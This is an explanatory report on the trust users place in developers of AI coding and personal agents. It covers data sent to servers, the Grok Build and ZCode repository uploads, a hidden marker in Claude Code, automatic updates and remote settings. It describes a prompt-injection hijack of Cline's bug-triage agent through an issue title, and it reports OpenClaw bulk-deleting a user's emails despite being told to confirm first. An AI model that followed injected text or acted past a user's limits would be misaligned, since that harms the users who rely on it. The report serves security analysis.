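# How much trust users must place in developers of AI agents with access to their systems

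## What a user hands over to an agent, and to whom

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, opening web pages or sending messages. Its two main parts are a language model and a client. The model takes in text and produces text, and usually runs on a company's servers. The client is the software on the user's machine that passes text between the user, the tools and the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, calls the client a harness: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

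An agent's developer is the company or project that makes and controls it. Installing the agent puts software the developer controls on the user's systems, which may hold customer records and passwords as well as the file the user wanted help with. How much the user must trust the developer depends on which text goes where, who can add to it on the way, and whose permissions the agent's commands run under.

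### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer runs a small online shop whose checkout page fails for some customers. She opens a coding agent in the project's folder and tells it to fix the bug and deploy the result.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The client assembles a first request to the model, containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's sentence. It sends this request to a server, which returns either a final answer or a "tool call", a structured request for the client to do something. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a command that prints a file named README. The client runs the command on the user's machine, adds the printed text to the conversation and sends the conversation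 back to the server. The file's contents have then left the machine without anyone choosing to upload them.

The loop repeats until the model outputs a plain message instead of another tool call, and one instruction can set off hundreds of calls. Codex resends the full history with each request, so later requests include any file the client read earlier, until the client condenses the conversation to save space.

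Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing a failing test: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each command depends on the output of the one before, so nobody lists the commands in advance. They also run with the user's own permissions, and Anthropic says that "if you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

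The deployment then needs a credential, meaning a password, key, token or logged-in session that lets its holder act as the user. The shop's cloud key is probably already on the laptop, in a settings file or an environment variable. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that desktop operating systems offer no good way to grant access to everything except the password manager, the bank and the cloud keys. Separate user accounts could keep these off limits, but in practice people do all their work under one. Unless the programmer has set up narrower access, the agent can do whatever her key allows, which may well include deleting the shop's database. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so she can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic says this mechanism cannot undo actions on databases or deployments.

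A user could insist on approving each command, and Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before file edits and shell commands. In recent versions, though, terminal sessions start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The classifier may catch more than a tired person clicking "approve" would, but it also means that users rely by default on the developer's software to check the developer's agent.

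### The parties in the chain

At least four parties contributed to that bug fix. The client's developer wrote the program on her machine and some of the text that went to the model. Anthropic tells users that if Claude Code follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a commit, the rule may have come from context that the client inserts. The model maker trained the system that produced the commands. A cloud host ran the computers the model worked on, and such a host can ordinarily access the text passing through them. Add-on developers wrote the small programs or instruction files that connect an agent to other services.

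Users can easily overlook the developers of add-ons. Many add-ons use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. OpenAI's Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A user who has vetted OpenAI therefore still has to decide whether to trust the developer of her calendar connector.

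One company may fill several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models; most of the others relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. OpenAI controls both the model behind ChatGPT Agent and the software around it. Control is more divided in HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, and the business customer configures the agent, so neither HubSpot nor the customer fully sees what the other has contributed.

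It is unclear whether relying on a single company or splitting the roles among several parties requires less trust. With a single company, users have only one party to assess and blame, but nobody else in the chain is in a position to notice if it misbehaves. Splitting the roles adds parties who can each do damage. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a case from January 2026 involving Cline, a coding assistant whose developer used a Claude session to sort incoming bug reports. An attacker filed a report with an instruction hidden in its title, which is an example of hijacking, where an outsider steers an agent through text it reads. The attacker then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package released as an official Cline update. As a result, thousands of machines ran a second agent, OpenClaw, with full system access. Their owners had chosen to trust Cline but had never decided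 whether to trust the bug-sorting workflow or OpenClaw.

### A consumer assistant, a coding agent and OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, seems to let users avoid trusting a developer. It first appeared in November 2025 and was formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. People typically give it orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Discord. Its second major version came out in August 2026 and, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), changed the installation process, memory and security, among other things.

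| | ChatGPT Agent (consumer assistant) | Claude Code and Codex (coding agents) | OpenClaw (self-hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | Usually the user's machine | The user's machine or server |
| What the agent can reach | Websites, including accounts the user opens to it | Project files and the command line | Files, command line, network, chat accounts |
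| Who makes the client | OpenAI | Anthropic; OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation with volunteers |
| Who makes the model | OpenAI | The same company, though Codex also accepts other servers | Whichever supplier the user picks |
| Can outsiders read the client's code? | No | Codex yes; Claude Code no, at the end of 2025 | Yes |

The consumer assistant protects the user's laptop by running its commands on another machine, but the user sees only what OpenAI displays of that machine. Claude Code, a coding agent, can access far more, but the user can also see more of what it does because it writes every message, command and result to a plain text file on the user's own disk.

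The announcement of the OpenClaw foundation promises an agent that "answers to you and you alone", which is fair as a description of the client but leaves out the other parties involved. The client's code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it, and no single company sells it. But Peter Steinberger, who created the project and still makes its technical decisions, now leads a team at OpenAI, one of the foundation's major donors. More importantly, an OpenClaw user with a commercial model still sends her text to that model's supplier. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Run an OpenClaw Agent* (2026), keeping the text on her own systems requires both a model on her own hardware and a network rule that blocks calls to outside models. NVIDIA has a product to sell, but the reasoning is sound, since running a local model does not stop the client from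 contacting a remote one.

Self-hosting also makes the user responsible for security work that a company would otherwise do. OpenClaw's *Security* describes cautious defaults for who may contact the agent; on most chat channels, an unknown sender receives only a pairing code. The defaults for what the agent may do are less cautious. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a single-operator installation runs commands on the host machine without approval prompts, which the maintainers say is intentional. They also tell operators to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage that manipulation can do. This is good advice, but the person who has to follow it may be a hobbyist who installed the agent on a laptop.

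### What is new about agents

A chatbot returns text, and the user decides what to do with it. If it suggests a destructive command, someone still has to run it, whereas an agent can run the command itself. Tech Brew's *The AI agent craze is molting into a security nightmare* adds that an always-on agent gives attackers more time to attack than a single chat session does and gathers passwords and keys in one place.

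Any program a user installs can typically read most of her files, so a text editor could steal a cloud key as easily as an agent could. But an ordinary program's behavior is written in its code, and a patient specialist can read the code or watch the program run. An agent's client contains the loop but not the actions, which come from the model at run time in response to the last command's output. Even a complete reading of OpenClaw's source would therefore not show what OpenClaw will do tomorrow.

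Constant contact with a server makes this worse. A text editor that sends a stream of documents to its maker looks suspicious, but an agent with a remote model must send a similar stream to work, so a user can't block it without disabling the agent.

Web browsers are the best counterexample, since they also constantly run instructions from remote servers. But browsers isolate each site from the others, and as Alpert notes, one site cannot read another's cookies. A desktop agent normally has no such barrier between the developer's code and the user's bank account.

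### Trust, trustworthiness and what remains

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), analysed trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with C, where C is something A cares about and B has some discretion in looking after it. B can be a firm. A gives B discretion so that B can deal with things A cannot foresee or has no time for, but B can abuse that discretion and pass the result off as an honest attempt. Baier's examples are surgeons and plumbers. A coding agent fits at least as well. If it repairs a checkout page and the new code writes card numbers to a log, the fault looks like sloppy work whether or not anybody intended it.

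Trust here means reliance on someone who could do harm and whom one cannot fully check. Baier defines it more narrowly as reliance on another's good will, which excludes counting only on the other party's habits or fear of punishment. That is a useful distinction but too narrow a definition for dealings with a software company, where users rely on contracts, penalties and the company's wish to keep its customers at least as much as on anyone's kindness. The idea that one cannot fully check the other party also comes from Baier. In a 1992 article quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from a Lutheran church body, she observed that only people with limited knowledge of others, and usually even less control over them, can give trust at all. An agent's user is in that position. Some of what Codex receives from OpenAI's server, including the full record of the model's reasoning,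 is encrypted. The user's client stores it and sends it back, but only the server can decrypt it.

Users can easily trust a developer who is not trustworthy. Tech Brew reports that when OpenClaw was still called Moltbot, a security expert published a fake add-on, and within days thousands of people had downloaded it and given it access to their files and logins. These people trusted the add-on, or at least acted as if they did, but their downloads were not evidence that it deserved trust. Nor are the 4.5 million new installations a week that OpenClaw's foundation advertises evidence that OpenClaw deserves it. Assurances do not help much either. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, treats the words "Trust me!" as a danger sign because healthy trust seldom needs to be announced.

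Trustworthiness also has two parts. In 1986 Baier summarized trust as reliance on others' "competence and willingness" to look after what one has entrusted to them. Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk from her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Neither this incident nor the earlier Cline case points to ill will by the agent's makers. Baier thought incompetence easier to remedy than ill will, which is probably right, though that would be little comfort to someone who had already lost messages. The distinction matters more when weighing evidence about a developer, because a security test can show that the developer builds careful software but not what it will choose to do with its position next year, after a sale or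 a bad quarter.

A useful measure of how much trust a particular user needs is remaining trust. This is the harm a developer could still cause through bad intentions, or permit through incompetence, after the user has applied every limit and check she can. It measures how much harm is possible, not how likely it is, so it can be large even when the developer is entirely honest. It also depends more on how the agent is set up than on which brand it is. If the programmer gives the agent a copy of the code on a spare machine with no credentials, reads the fix and deploys it herself, she is still exposed to any flaw she failed to spot, and a copy of her code is still on someone's server. If she runs the same agent on her everyday laptop with a standing cloud key, she exposes roughly everything her account can reach.

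Baier wrote that a person who relies on threats alone would be sensible to shrink the other party's discretion to virtually zero. Users can similarly limit an agent's discretion, but that discretion is why they use an agent. According to Krebs on Security, OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life.

The programmer can be harmed in three ways. First, the client sends out data, such as her code, error logs with customers' names in them, and a key that some command happened to print. It may also send files the task didn't need, as some clients have been recorded doing. Second, the developer can change the product later. The client she examined in March may update itself in April, and the model and its hidden instructions can change on the server without any file on her laptop changing. Third, the agent's own actions can harm her if it makes a mistake, runs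 a hijacked command, or uses a model that serves someone else.

Closing one route does little to close the others. An OpenClaw user who runs a local model behind a strict network block has dealt with most of the first route, and with much of the second as long as she declines updates, but the agent can still delete her files.

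## What the agent sends back to its developer

An agent that uses a remote model has to send text off the user's machine, so the fact that it sends data is little evidence of misuse. The user needs to know which data it sent and why the developer wanted it. A coding agent can send task text, usage statistics and copies of files.

Task text is the conversation that the client sends to the model, including any files the agent has read. Usage statistics are short records of events, such as a session starting or a command failing, which developers use to count their users and find faults. These statistics may go to a company the user has never dealt with. The pseudonymous researcher cereblab (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026) recorded the coding agent Grok Build sending statistics to the analytics firm Mixpanel as well as to its developer, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now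 part of SpaceX). File copies are files that the client sends for purposes other than the task, such as backup, search, debugging or training, so an agent can repair a checkout page, for example, without sending them.

A developer can also hide information about the user in the text the agent sends to the model. According to *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Claude Code at one point checked users' proxy settings and whether their time zone was Chinese, then encoded the result in inconspicuous characters in the model's standing instructions. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that this was an experiment to counter account abuse and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). The amount of data was tiny, but someone who checked only where the traffic went would have seen nothing unusual.

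File copies can expose far more, because they can contain an entire project, including parts that no task has touched. In 2026 outside researchers found two coding agents that were set up to make such copies by default. They found Grok Build in July and ZCode, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), in September. Both agents copied the project's history along with its current files. Programmers usually keep that history with Git, a tool that stores every committed version of every file in a hidden folder named .git. A project under Git is called a repository. If the shop's programmer committed her cloud key by mistake and removed it the next day, the key is still in that folder.

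### Testing Grok Build with planted files

Agents encrypt their traffic, so an observer on the network can see how much data goes to which address but cannot read it. The researcher cereblab read Grok Build's traffic with mitmproxy, a free tool that sits between a program and the internet. cereblab set a Mac to trust mitmproxy's certificate, a file used to verify a server's identity. Grok Build then made its encrypted connection to mitmproxy, which decrypted the requests, saved them and passed them on to xAI. A program can prevent this by accepting only its developer's own certificate, but Grok Build version 0.2.93 did not.

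Captured traffic is often compressed or split into pieces, so it is hard to tell which file a piece came from. cereblab therefore planted files containing strings that existed nowhere else. If such a string appears in a captured request, the file that held it has left the machine. The planted passwords were fake, so the test exposed nothing of value. cereblab published the results on 10 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026).

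One result was that the agent sent the model the unredacted contents of .env, a file of passwords it had read while working. The client also uploaded an archive containing a second copy to xAI's storage. Any agent that uses a remote model may send it a password file if the agent reads one, but xAI chose to store the second copy.

In one test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. The model seems to have followed the instruction, since in an earlier run with a similar prompt, it was sent nothing from a file that the prompt put off limits. The client still uploaded the whole repository as a git bundle, a single file from which Git can rebuild a project. cereblab extracted the bundle from the captured request and rebuilt the project, which contained the full history of four commits and 47 files, including the planted file with its marker intact. A second, unrelated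 repository gave the same result.

cereblab also ran Grok Build on 12 GB of random files that the agent never read. About 192 KB went to the model and 5.10 GiB went to storage, and the upload was still running when cereblab stopped recording. Most of the storage requests succeeded after the account had hit its usage limit and the server had begun refusing requests to the model. Whatever the uploads were for, they were not helping the model answer.

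In a comment on cereblab's analysis, a developer called wetlink reported the same behavior on a second machine, where logs showed 339 repository uploads being queued. In one session, the user's entire home directory was queued for upload.

Network measurements can also mislead. cereblab at first wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing, because a tool measuring one Grok process showed less than 1 MB leaving. A separate process was doing the uploading, and some of the data went straight to Google's addresses, where xAI rented the storage. A user who watches only the agent's main process, or blocks only the developer's domain, could make the same mistake.

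The cereblab tests did not show that xAI trained on the files or that anyone there read them. They also did not cover files that Git is set to ignore. A git bundle holds only committed material, so it probably did not include those files.

Coding agents do not normally upload whole repositories. The Hacker News (2026) summarizes cereblab's comparison with rival tools, in which Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but its test on a realistic task hit a usage limit before finishing, so the evidence for Gemini is weaker.

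### Sending, storing and training

Before a repository ends up in a training set, the client sends it, the server accepts it, the company stores it, and someone selects it for training. A setting can act at any of these steps, and a training setting typically acts at the last one. It limits what the company may do with data it already holds, so the client doesn't need to check the setting before sending the repository.

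Grok Build had a setting labelled "Improve the model", which a worried user would probably turn off. When cereblab turned it off, the client still uploaded the whole repository, and xAI's server kept sending the client a settings message with uploads enabled. wetlink found that a line in a configuration file does disable repository uploads, but a user who didn't know about the uploads would be unlikely to look for it.

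xAI stopped the uploads on 13 July without updating anyone's software. The Hacker News reports that cereblab retested version 0.2.93 six times and saw no storage uploads, because the server's settings message now disabled them. This was a remote setting, a switch on the developer's server that changes how an installed client behaves, and xAI could presumably have switched the uploads back on just as quietly. The company released Grok Build's source code two days later, and Willison (2026) found disabled remnants of the upload code in it.

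SpaceX said on X that it never stored code from business teams with zero data retention, a promise not to store what the company receives. It said consumers could use the /privacy command to turn off retention and delete data already uploaded. cereblab captured the traffic and found that the command controls what the company keeps but does not block what the client software sends. The command therefore helps a user who mainly worries about a later leak from xAI's storage, but not one whose contract forbids sending a customer's code to anyone.

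Musk defended retention as helpful for debugging. Gergely replies in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that Git history and password files don't help with that. This slightly overstates the case, since an engineer trying to reproduce a failed edit would want the project exactly as it was. But that hardly requires uploading the whole history of every user's project before anything has gone wrong. The Hacker News noted that xAI had not said why it uploaded full repositories by default, how long it kept them or how many users it affected.

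Musk also promised that all previously uploaded user data would be "completely and utterly deleted". SpaceX later said it had turned off default retention from 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. Outsiders could not check this, because a network capture on the user's machine can prove that a file arrived but not that xAI later deleted it from its servers. Backups may also survive that the company itself has lost track of. The Hacker News therefore advises users to replace any credential that Grok Build could have sent, including those they committed and later deleted. Once a credential is cancelled, copies of it are useless, so users who do this don't have to rely on xAI to delete them.

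### ZCode's encrypted archive

ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, tells how a routine hunt for disk space turned up a 313 MB encrypted file in ZCode's data folder. A status file beside it recorded that the client had packed up 345 MB of a commercial project and had tried and failed 564 times to upload it.

By taking apart the client's code, ferstar reconstructed the route:

1. The client asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload.
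2. The server replies with the permission and a public key, which can lock data but cannot unlock it.
3. The client compresses the project, encrypts it and sends it directly to storage on Alibaba Cloud.
4. Alibaba's service notifies Z.ai that the archive has arrived.

Only the matching private key can open the archive, and Z.ai's server never sends that key to the user. Neither ferstar nor ZCode could open the archive.

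This encryption would defeat a test like cereblab's, because the client scrambles any planted marker before the data reaches the network. However, the client kept a plain-text list of what it had packed. Tokenstead's *ZCode uploads your git history; Z.ai holds the only key* reproduces ferstar's breakdown of the 42,411 files. By size, 86.6% was project history, mostly cached copies of large files, and 13.4% was current source code and documents. Cornelißen (2026), in *ZCode lädt Git-Historie heimlich hoch*, adds that the client sent its global settings and instruction files, which apply to all of a user's projects.

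ZCode had rules to leave out key files and anything over 1 MB, but according to 虎嗅网, it let the history folder through before applying them. ZCode would therefore also have sent a key file that a programmer had committed and then deleted.

ferstar concludes that a key only the server can use has a single purpose, which is to let the server read the code. That is too strong as a general rule, because encrypting data with the recipient's key also keeps out eavesdroppers and, in this case, Alibaba. It does count against one harmless explanation. If the archive existed so that users could undo the agent's edits, their own client should have been able to open it.

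ZCode showed users two settings that appeared relevant, but ferstar found from the code that neither stopped it from packing and uploading an archive while the user was logged in. "Optimize Experience" controlled whether Z.ai could train on the data, and "Repo Snapshot Indexing" controlled whether the server built a searchable index of the archive after receiving it.

| Client | Setting | What it governs | Does it stop the sending? |
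|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | "Improve the model" | Training | No |
| Grok Build | /privacy command | Retention | No |
| Grok Build | Line in a configuration file | Repository upload | Yes, in wetlink's tests |
| ZCode | "Optimize Experience" | Training | No |
| ZCode | "Repo Snapshot Indexing" | Indexing on the server | No |

### What left the machines

ferstar's large archive apparently never got out. All 564 recorded attempts had failed, and the file was still sitting in a folder for pending uploads. ferstar then tried a small public repository. This time the server accepted a snapshot of 538 files, about 15 KB after compression, as Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, reports.

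So ferstar's own evidence of a completed upload concerns a small amount of code that was already public. Other people found evidence on their own machines. The client writes a specific entry in its local records after the server accepts an upload, and only then. Cornelißen describes tests by a developer called Zuixi, who found this entry on both test machines, one of which had "Repo Snapshot Indexing" turned off. The blogger Feng Ruohang also found accepted uploads on his Mac. 虎嗅网 reports one or more, while Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, reports at least three.

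Businesses reported much larger exposures. 虎嗅网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) describes complaint groups with nearly 400 developers. One firm, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, counted six affected workspaces, the largest 410 MB, and had to explain to its customers whether their data had left the company. As of late September, the parties still disagreed about how much data had reached Z.ai. As ferstar's case shows, the presence of a large archive on a laptop does not establish how much was sent.

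### Z.ai's explanation and the outside checks

Z.ai apologized on the evening of 18 September, the day ferstar published. It traced the problem to a code indexing feature that supports rolling back to earlier versions and Repo Wiki, which writes project documentation. The company said that generating a wiki page on its servers could trigger an upload, and that the feature had been on by default in the period after launch. It also said that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready and that it had fixed the problem.

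Parts of this fit the code. A wiki generator that runs on a server needs to read the project, which would explain why Z.ai held the key, and Stan reports that a wiki update was one of two triggers for packing. But the other trigger fired before every prompt, whether or not the user wanted a wiki, and ferstar's logs showed 62 captures in a single session. A wiki also does not need the project's history. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) points out that, according to Z.ai's current documentation, Repo Wiki does not read the .git folder. The phrase "on by default" suggests that users could have turned the feature off, but neither of the visible settings did that.

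Chengming also disputes the fix. 虎嗅网's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026) describes a formal letter in which the firm says it detected uploads in the early hours of 18 September. The apology came that evening, so this does not show that the fix failed. But if Chengming is right, the uploads were still happening hours before Z.ai described them as a problem of the feature's early days.

Within days, Z.ai had at least partly kept its promises to publish ZCode's source code and bring in outside reviewers. It put the code on GitHub on 21 September. According to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026), version 3.14.0 removed Repo Wiki and the code that made and uploaded snapshots. ferstar examined the release and confirmed that the upload code was gone. But Z.ai published the project with only two commits, without its earlier development history,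 so outsiders cannot tell when it added the uploads or how its engineers described them at the time.

The outside checks didn't answer everything users wanted to know. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found no data in the storage area that had received the uploads. The security firm NSFOCUS reported that the storage area itself was gone. Z.ai announced these findings three days after ferstar's post. The storage would have been empty by then whether Z.ai destroyed each upload immediately, as it claimed, or deleted them all over the weekend. The findings also can't show whether anyone decrypted or copied the archives beforehand.

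TechNode reported that, as of 24 September, Z.ai had not released the full audit reports or said whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the archives. Chengming has asked for the access logs and proof of deletion. The logs could help show whether anyone accessed the archives, but Z.ai would supply them.

### Careless engineering or deliberate collection

A stray line of code cannot explain either company's uploads. Grok Build changed its upload method as repositories grew, sending small ones in a single request and large ones in pieces. ZCode kept retrying, and when ferstar deleted the pending archive, the client built a new one within half an hour. ZCode's release notes for 16 September, two days before ferstar published, said that repository snapshot uploads now used less memory, so its engineers must have known about the feature. Z.ai later deleted that line from the notes, according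 to 虎嗅网.

The companies' reasons for wanting the copies are harder to establish. 虎嗅网 gives several reasons a developer might want them for training. A project's history records how and why its code changed, which teaches a model more than the finished code does. A snapshot taken before each prompt, combined with a record of whether the user later undid the agent's edit, is a graded example of the kind companies pay people to produce. Private projects are also useful for testing, since no model has trained on them.

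The contents of ZCode's archive, however, suggest that it wasn't meant for gathering training data. Someone gathering training data would want the prompts and the edits, but more than half of ferstar's archive was a cache of large files, which cost money to store and are of little use for training a coding model. 虎嗅网 thinks it more likely that engineers reused a general packing routine without trimming it, and that secretly collecting paying customers' code would have been a bad business decision. Gergely similarly suspects that Grok Build's behavior came from a few engineers who wanted easier debugging.

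The most plausible reading is that the companies built the upload deliberately but were careless about how much it included, since someone at each company decided to copy users' projects to a server by default and to leave the visible settings with no effect on the upload. Nothing published so far shows that either company trained on the code, and Z.ai denies it. But once a company holds a repository, it can use it for purposes other than the original one, so code collected for debugging could later be used for training.

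## What the developer can change after installation

An inspection shows how one version of an agent behaved on one day. Claude Code reached version 2.1.91 on 2 April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, a web developer called Thereallo examined version 2.1.196 at the end of June, which Anthropic had signed on 29 June. Even if Anthropic skipped some of the 105 version numbers in those 88 days, a small online shop is not going to inspect a new version every day or two.

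Examining every version of the client would not catch every change, because the developer can also change an installed client through a remote setting, alter the model or its instructions, or stop providing the service. Users can usually refuse updates, but they can refuse only some remote settings and very few changes to the model, and they cannot stop the developer from withdrawing the service.

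### Automatic updates

Claude Code's standard installation updates itself without asking the user. Anthropic says the client looks for new versions at startup and while running, installs them in the background, and switches to them at the next launch. Users can check the version number with a short command, but those who don't will probably notice an update only when something works differently.

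She can stop the background update checks with one setting, or block manual updates as well with a stricter one. If she installed Claude Code through a package manager such as Homebrew or apt, it updates only when she upgrades it, unless she chooses otherwise. She can also delay updates by choosing the "stable" channel, which offers a version about a week old and skips releases with major faults. The default channel delivers each release immediately. The drawback of delaying is that a new model can require a newer client than the stable channel offers.

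Turning updates off also means missing repairs. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. SC Media reports that these commands could have stolen cloud keys, and that an attacker might have disguised the project as a coding test. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April, released a fix on 12 May and published its bulletin on 23 June. Users who had updated by mid-May were protected more than five weeks before attackers could read about the flaw in the bulletin, but users who had turned updates off were still exposed.

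### An outsider in Amazon's release channel

Fast updates are only as safe as the developer's own security. A year earlier, an attacker had put malicious code into an official release of the same assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held an access token with overly broad permissions for GitHub, the site hosting its source code. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

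According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the added commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS found that they reached users' machines but failed to run because the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

The extension's source code was public, and outside researchers reported the change to AWS. This helped get the code removed, but only after it had been included in a release. A digital signature would not have warned anyone either, since a signature shows who published a program and this one came from Amazon. The Cline attack of January 2026 also ended in a malicious official update. A user who accepts automatic updates is therefore trusting the developer both to mean well and to protect its build system and its staff's accounts.

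Waiting a week before updating gives other people time to discover a bad release. The delay helps less when the malicious code fails quietly, as it did here, because there is no damage to notice. Refusing all updates could have made things worse, because the code remained in existing copies of version 1.84.0, which AWS told customers to stop using.

Users also depended on AWS to tell them accurately what had happened. AWS at first said that the incident "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later, it updated its bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had shipped with the extension.

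### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Developers can also deliberately add unannounced features through updates. Claude Code, for example, ran a hidden check of proxies and time zones and put the result in the date line of the model's standing instructions. Thereallo and a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the check at the end of June 2026.

The code altered the date line only if the user had set the client to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's. Companies do this to pass traffic through an internal gateway, and resellers do it to pass customers' requests through their own servers. The code would not have marked a programmer in Shanghai who used a VPN but had not changed the address.

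If the address had been changed, the client checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi. It also compared the address with a list of domains and a list of words associated with Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". The domain list had 147 entries, including Baidu, Alibaba and services reselling access to Claude, according to a developer's report summarized in 机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026). Claude Code stored both lists scrambled, so a simple text search of the program would not have found them.

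The line normally reads "Today's date is 2026-06-30." If the time zone matched, the client replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. It also chose the apostrophe from four similar characters, depending on the result of the address check.

| What the address matched | Character in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| Neither list | Ordinary straight apostrophe |
| The domain list | Right single quotation mark |
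| The AI company words | Modifier letter apostrophe |
| Both | Modifier letter prime |

Two date styles and four kinds of apostrophe give eight combinations, enough to encode three bits of information. Thereallo did not call the feature malicious, but a user reading the line on screen would almost certainly have missed it.

LegitMichel777 traced the marker to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, so it had been shipping for nearly three months. The release notes did not mention it. A user who had carefully examined Claude Code in February would have received the marker through an ordinary update, and using the stable channel would have delayed it by about a week.

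Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who confirmed the experiment, said that it began in March and was aimed at unauthorized resellers as well as distillation. He said his team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while. The motive is believable, since Anthropic does not offer its models in China and had accused several Chinese companies of copying them. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) reports that the removal was due in the 1 July release. Noqta (2026) adds that the changelog did not mention the removal either, though better-established outlets do not report this.

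Critics mostly objected to the concealment. Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have sent the information in a documented field or described the check in its release notes. Some users 屠 quoted replied that many programs collect a user's time zone and network details. That's true, but users can read about ordinary usage statistics and decide whether to block them.

Anthropic had a practical reason to keep the marker secret, because a reseller could remove a documented field. Thereallo argued that a determined reseller could defeat the hidden version just as easily by changing the server's name or the time zone, so the marker would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual setups. Thereallo probably underrates the marker, which may have caught careless resellers while nobody knew about it. Still, Anthropic's reason for secrecy would justify hiding almost any check from users, so it is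 a poor rule for a program that can read their files.

Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*, reports that Alibaba responded to the discovery by banning its employees from using Claude Code for work, citing "back-door risks". The marker gave Anthropic no new access to anyone's computer, but the automatic updater already lets the company install any code it likes.

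### Remote settings

A remote setting can take effect faster than an update because the developer doesn't have to ship a new client. This helps the developer respond to problems, as xAI did when it used a remote setting to stop Grok Build's uploads. But the same version of a program can also behave differently from one day to the next.

Claude Code fetches switches called feature flags from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists features that depend on them, including the import command, messages to sessions on other machines, and the option on several plans to start in auto mode by default. In auto mode, the classifier replaces most approval prompts. The flags may not have arrived during the first session after installation, so the client can start in manual mode that time and in auto mode the next. Someone who tests only the first session may therefore see more approval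 prompts than she will in later sessions.

A user can block the flags by setting any of four variables. One of them also turns off usage statistics, so some people will block the flags without intending to. When the flags are blocked, the listed features stop working or need manual setup. Sessions that reach Claude through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, normally skip the flags anyway.

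Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, and people who read it described further uses for such switches. aaronmedina-dev's *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* says Anthropic uses them for gradual rollouts and for A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a feature. 屠 mentions a switch that adds fake tool calls to requests to make Claude's output less useful as training data for a rival. Anthropic's documentation confirms that the flags exist but not these particular uses, so the leak is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove what runs on users' machines today.

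Businesses on the Team and Enterprise plans have a more powerful channel. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains how the owners of a company's account can write settings for all its users. The client fetches these settings from Anthropic at startup and checks for changes every hour. The settings can restrict what the agent may do, but can also include hooks, which are shell commands that the client runs at set moments, such as after every file edit.

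In a terminal session, the user sees a dialog describing any hooks or other risky settings before they apply. If she rejects them, Claude Code closes, so she can't keep using it without accepting them. Other settings, including the choice of model and extra written instructions for Claude, apply without a dialog. Scripts, the chat panel in the VS Code editor and the Code tab of Anthropic's desktop app cannot show the dialog. In these cases, the client applies the risky settings for that run without asking, and the user sees the dialog only when she next opens a terminal session.

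The customer's administrators write these settings, but Anthropic's servers deliver them, so the customer also relies on nobody tampering with them there. An employee can avoid the settings fairly easily on a computer the customer does not manage. Anthropic describes the system as a client-side control and "not a security boundary".

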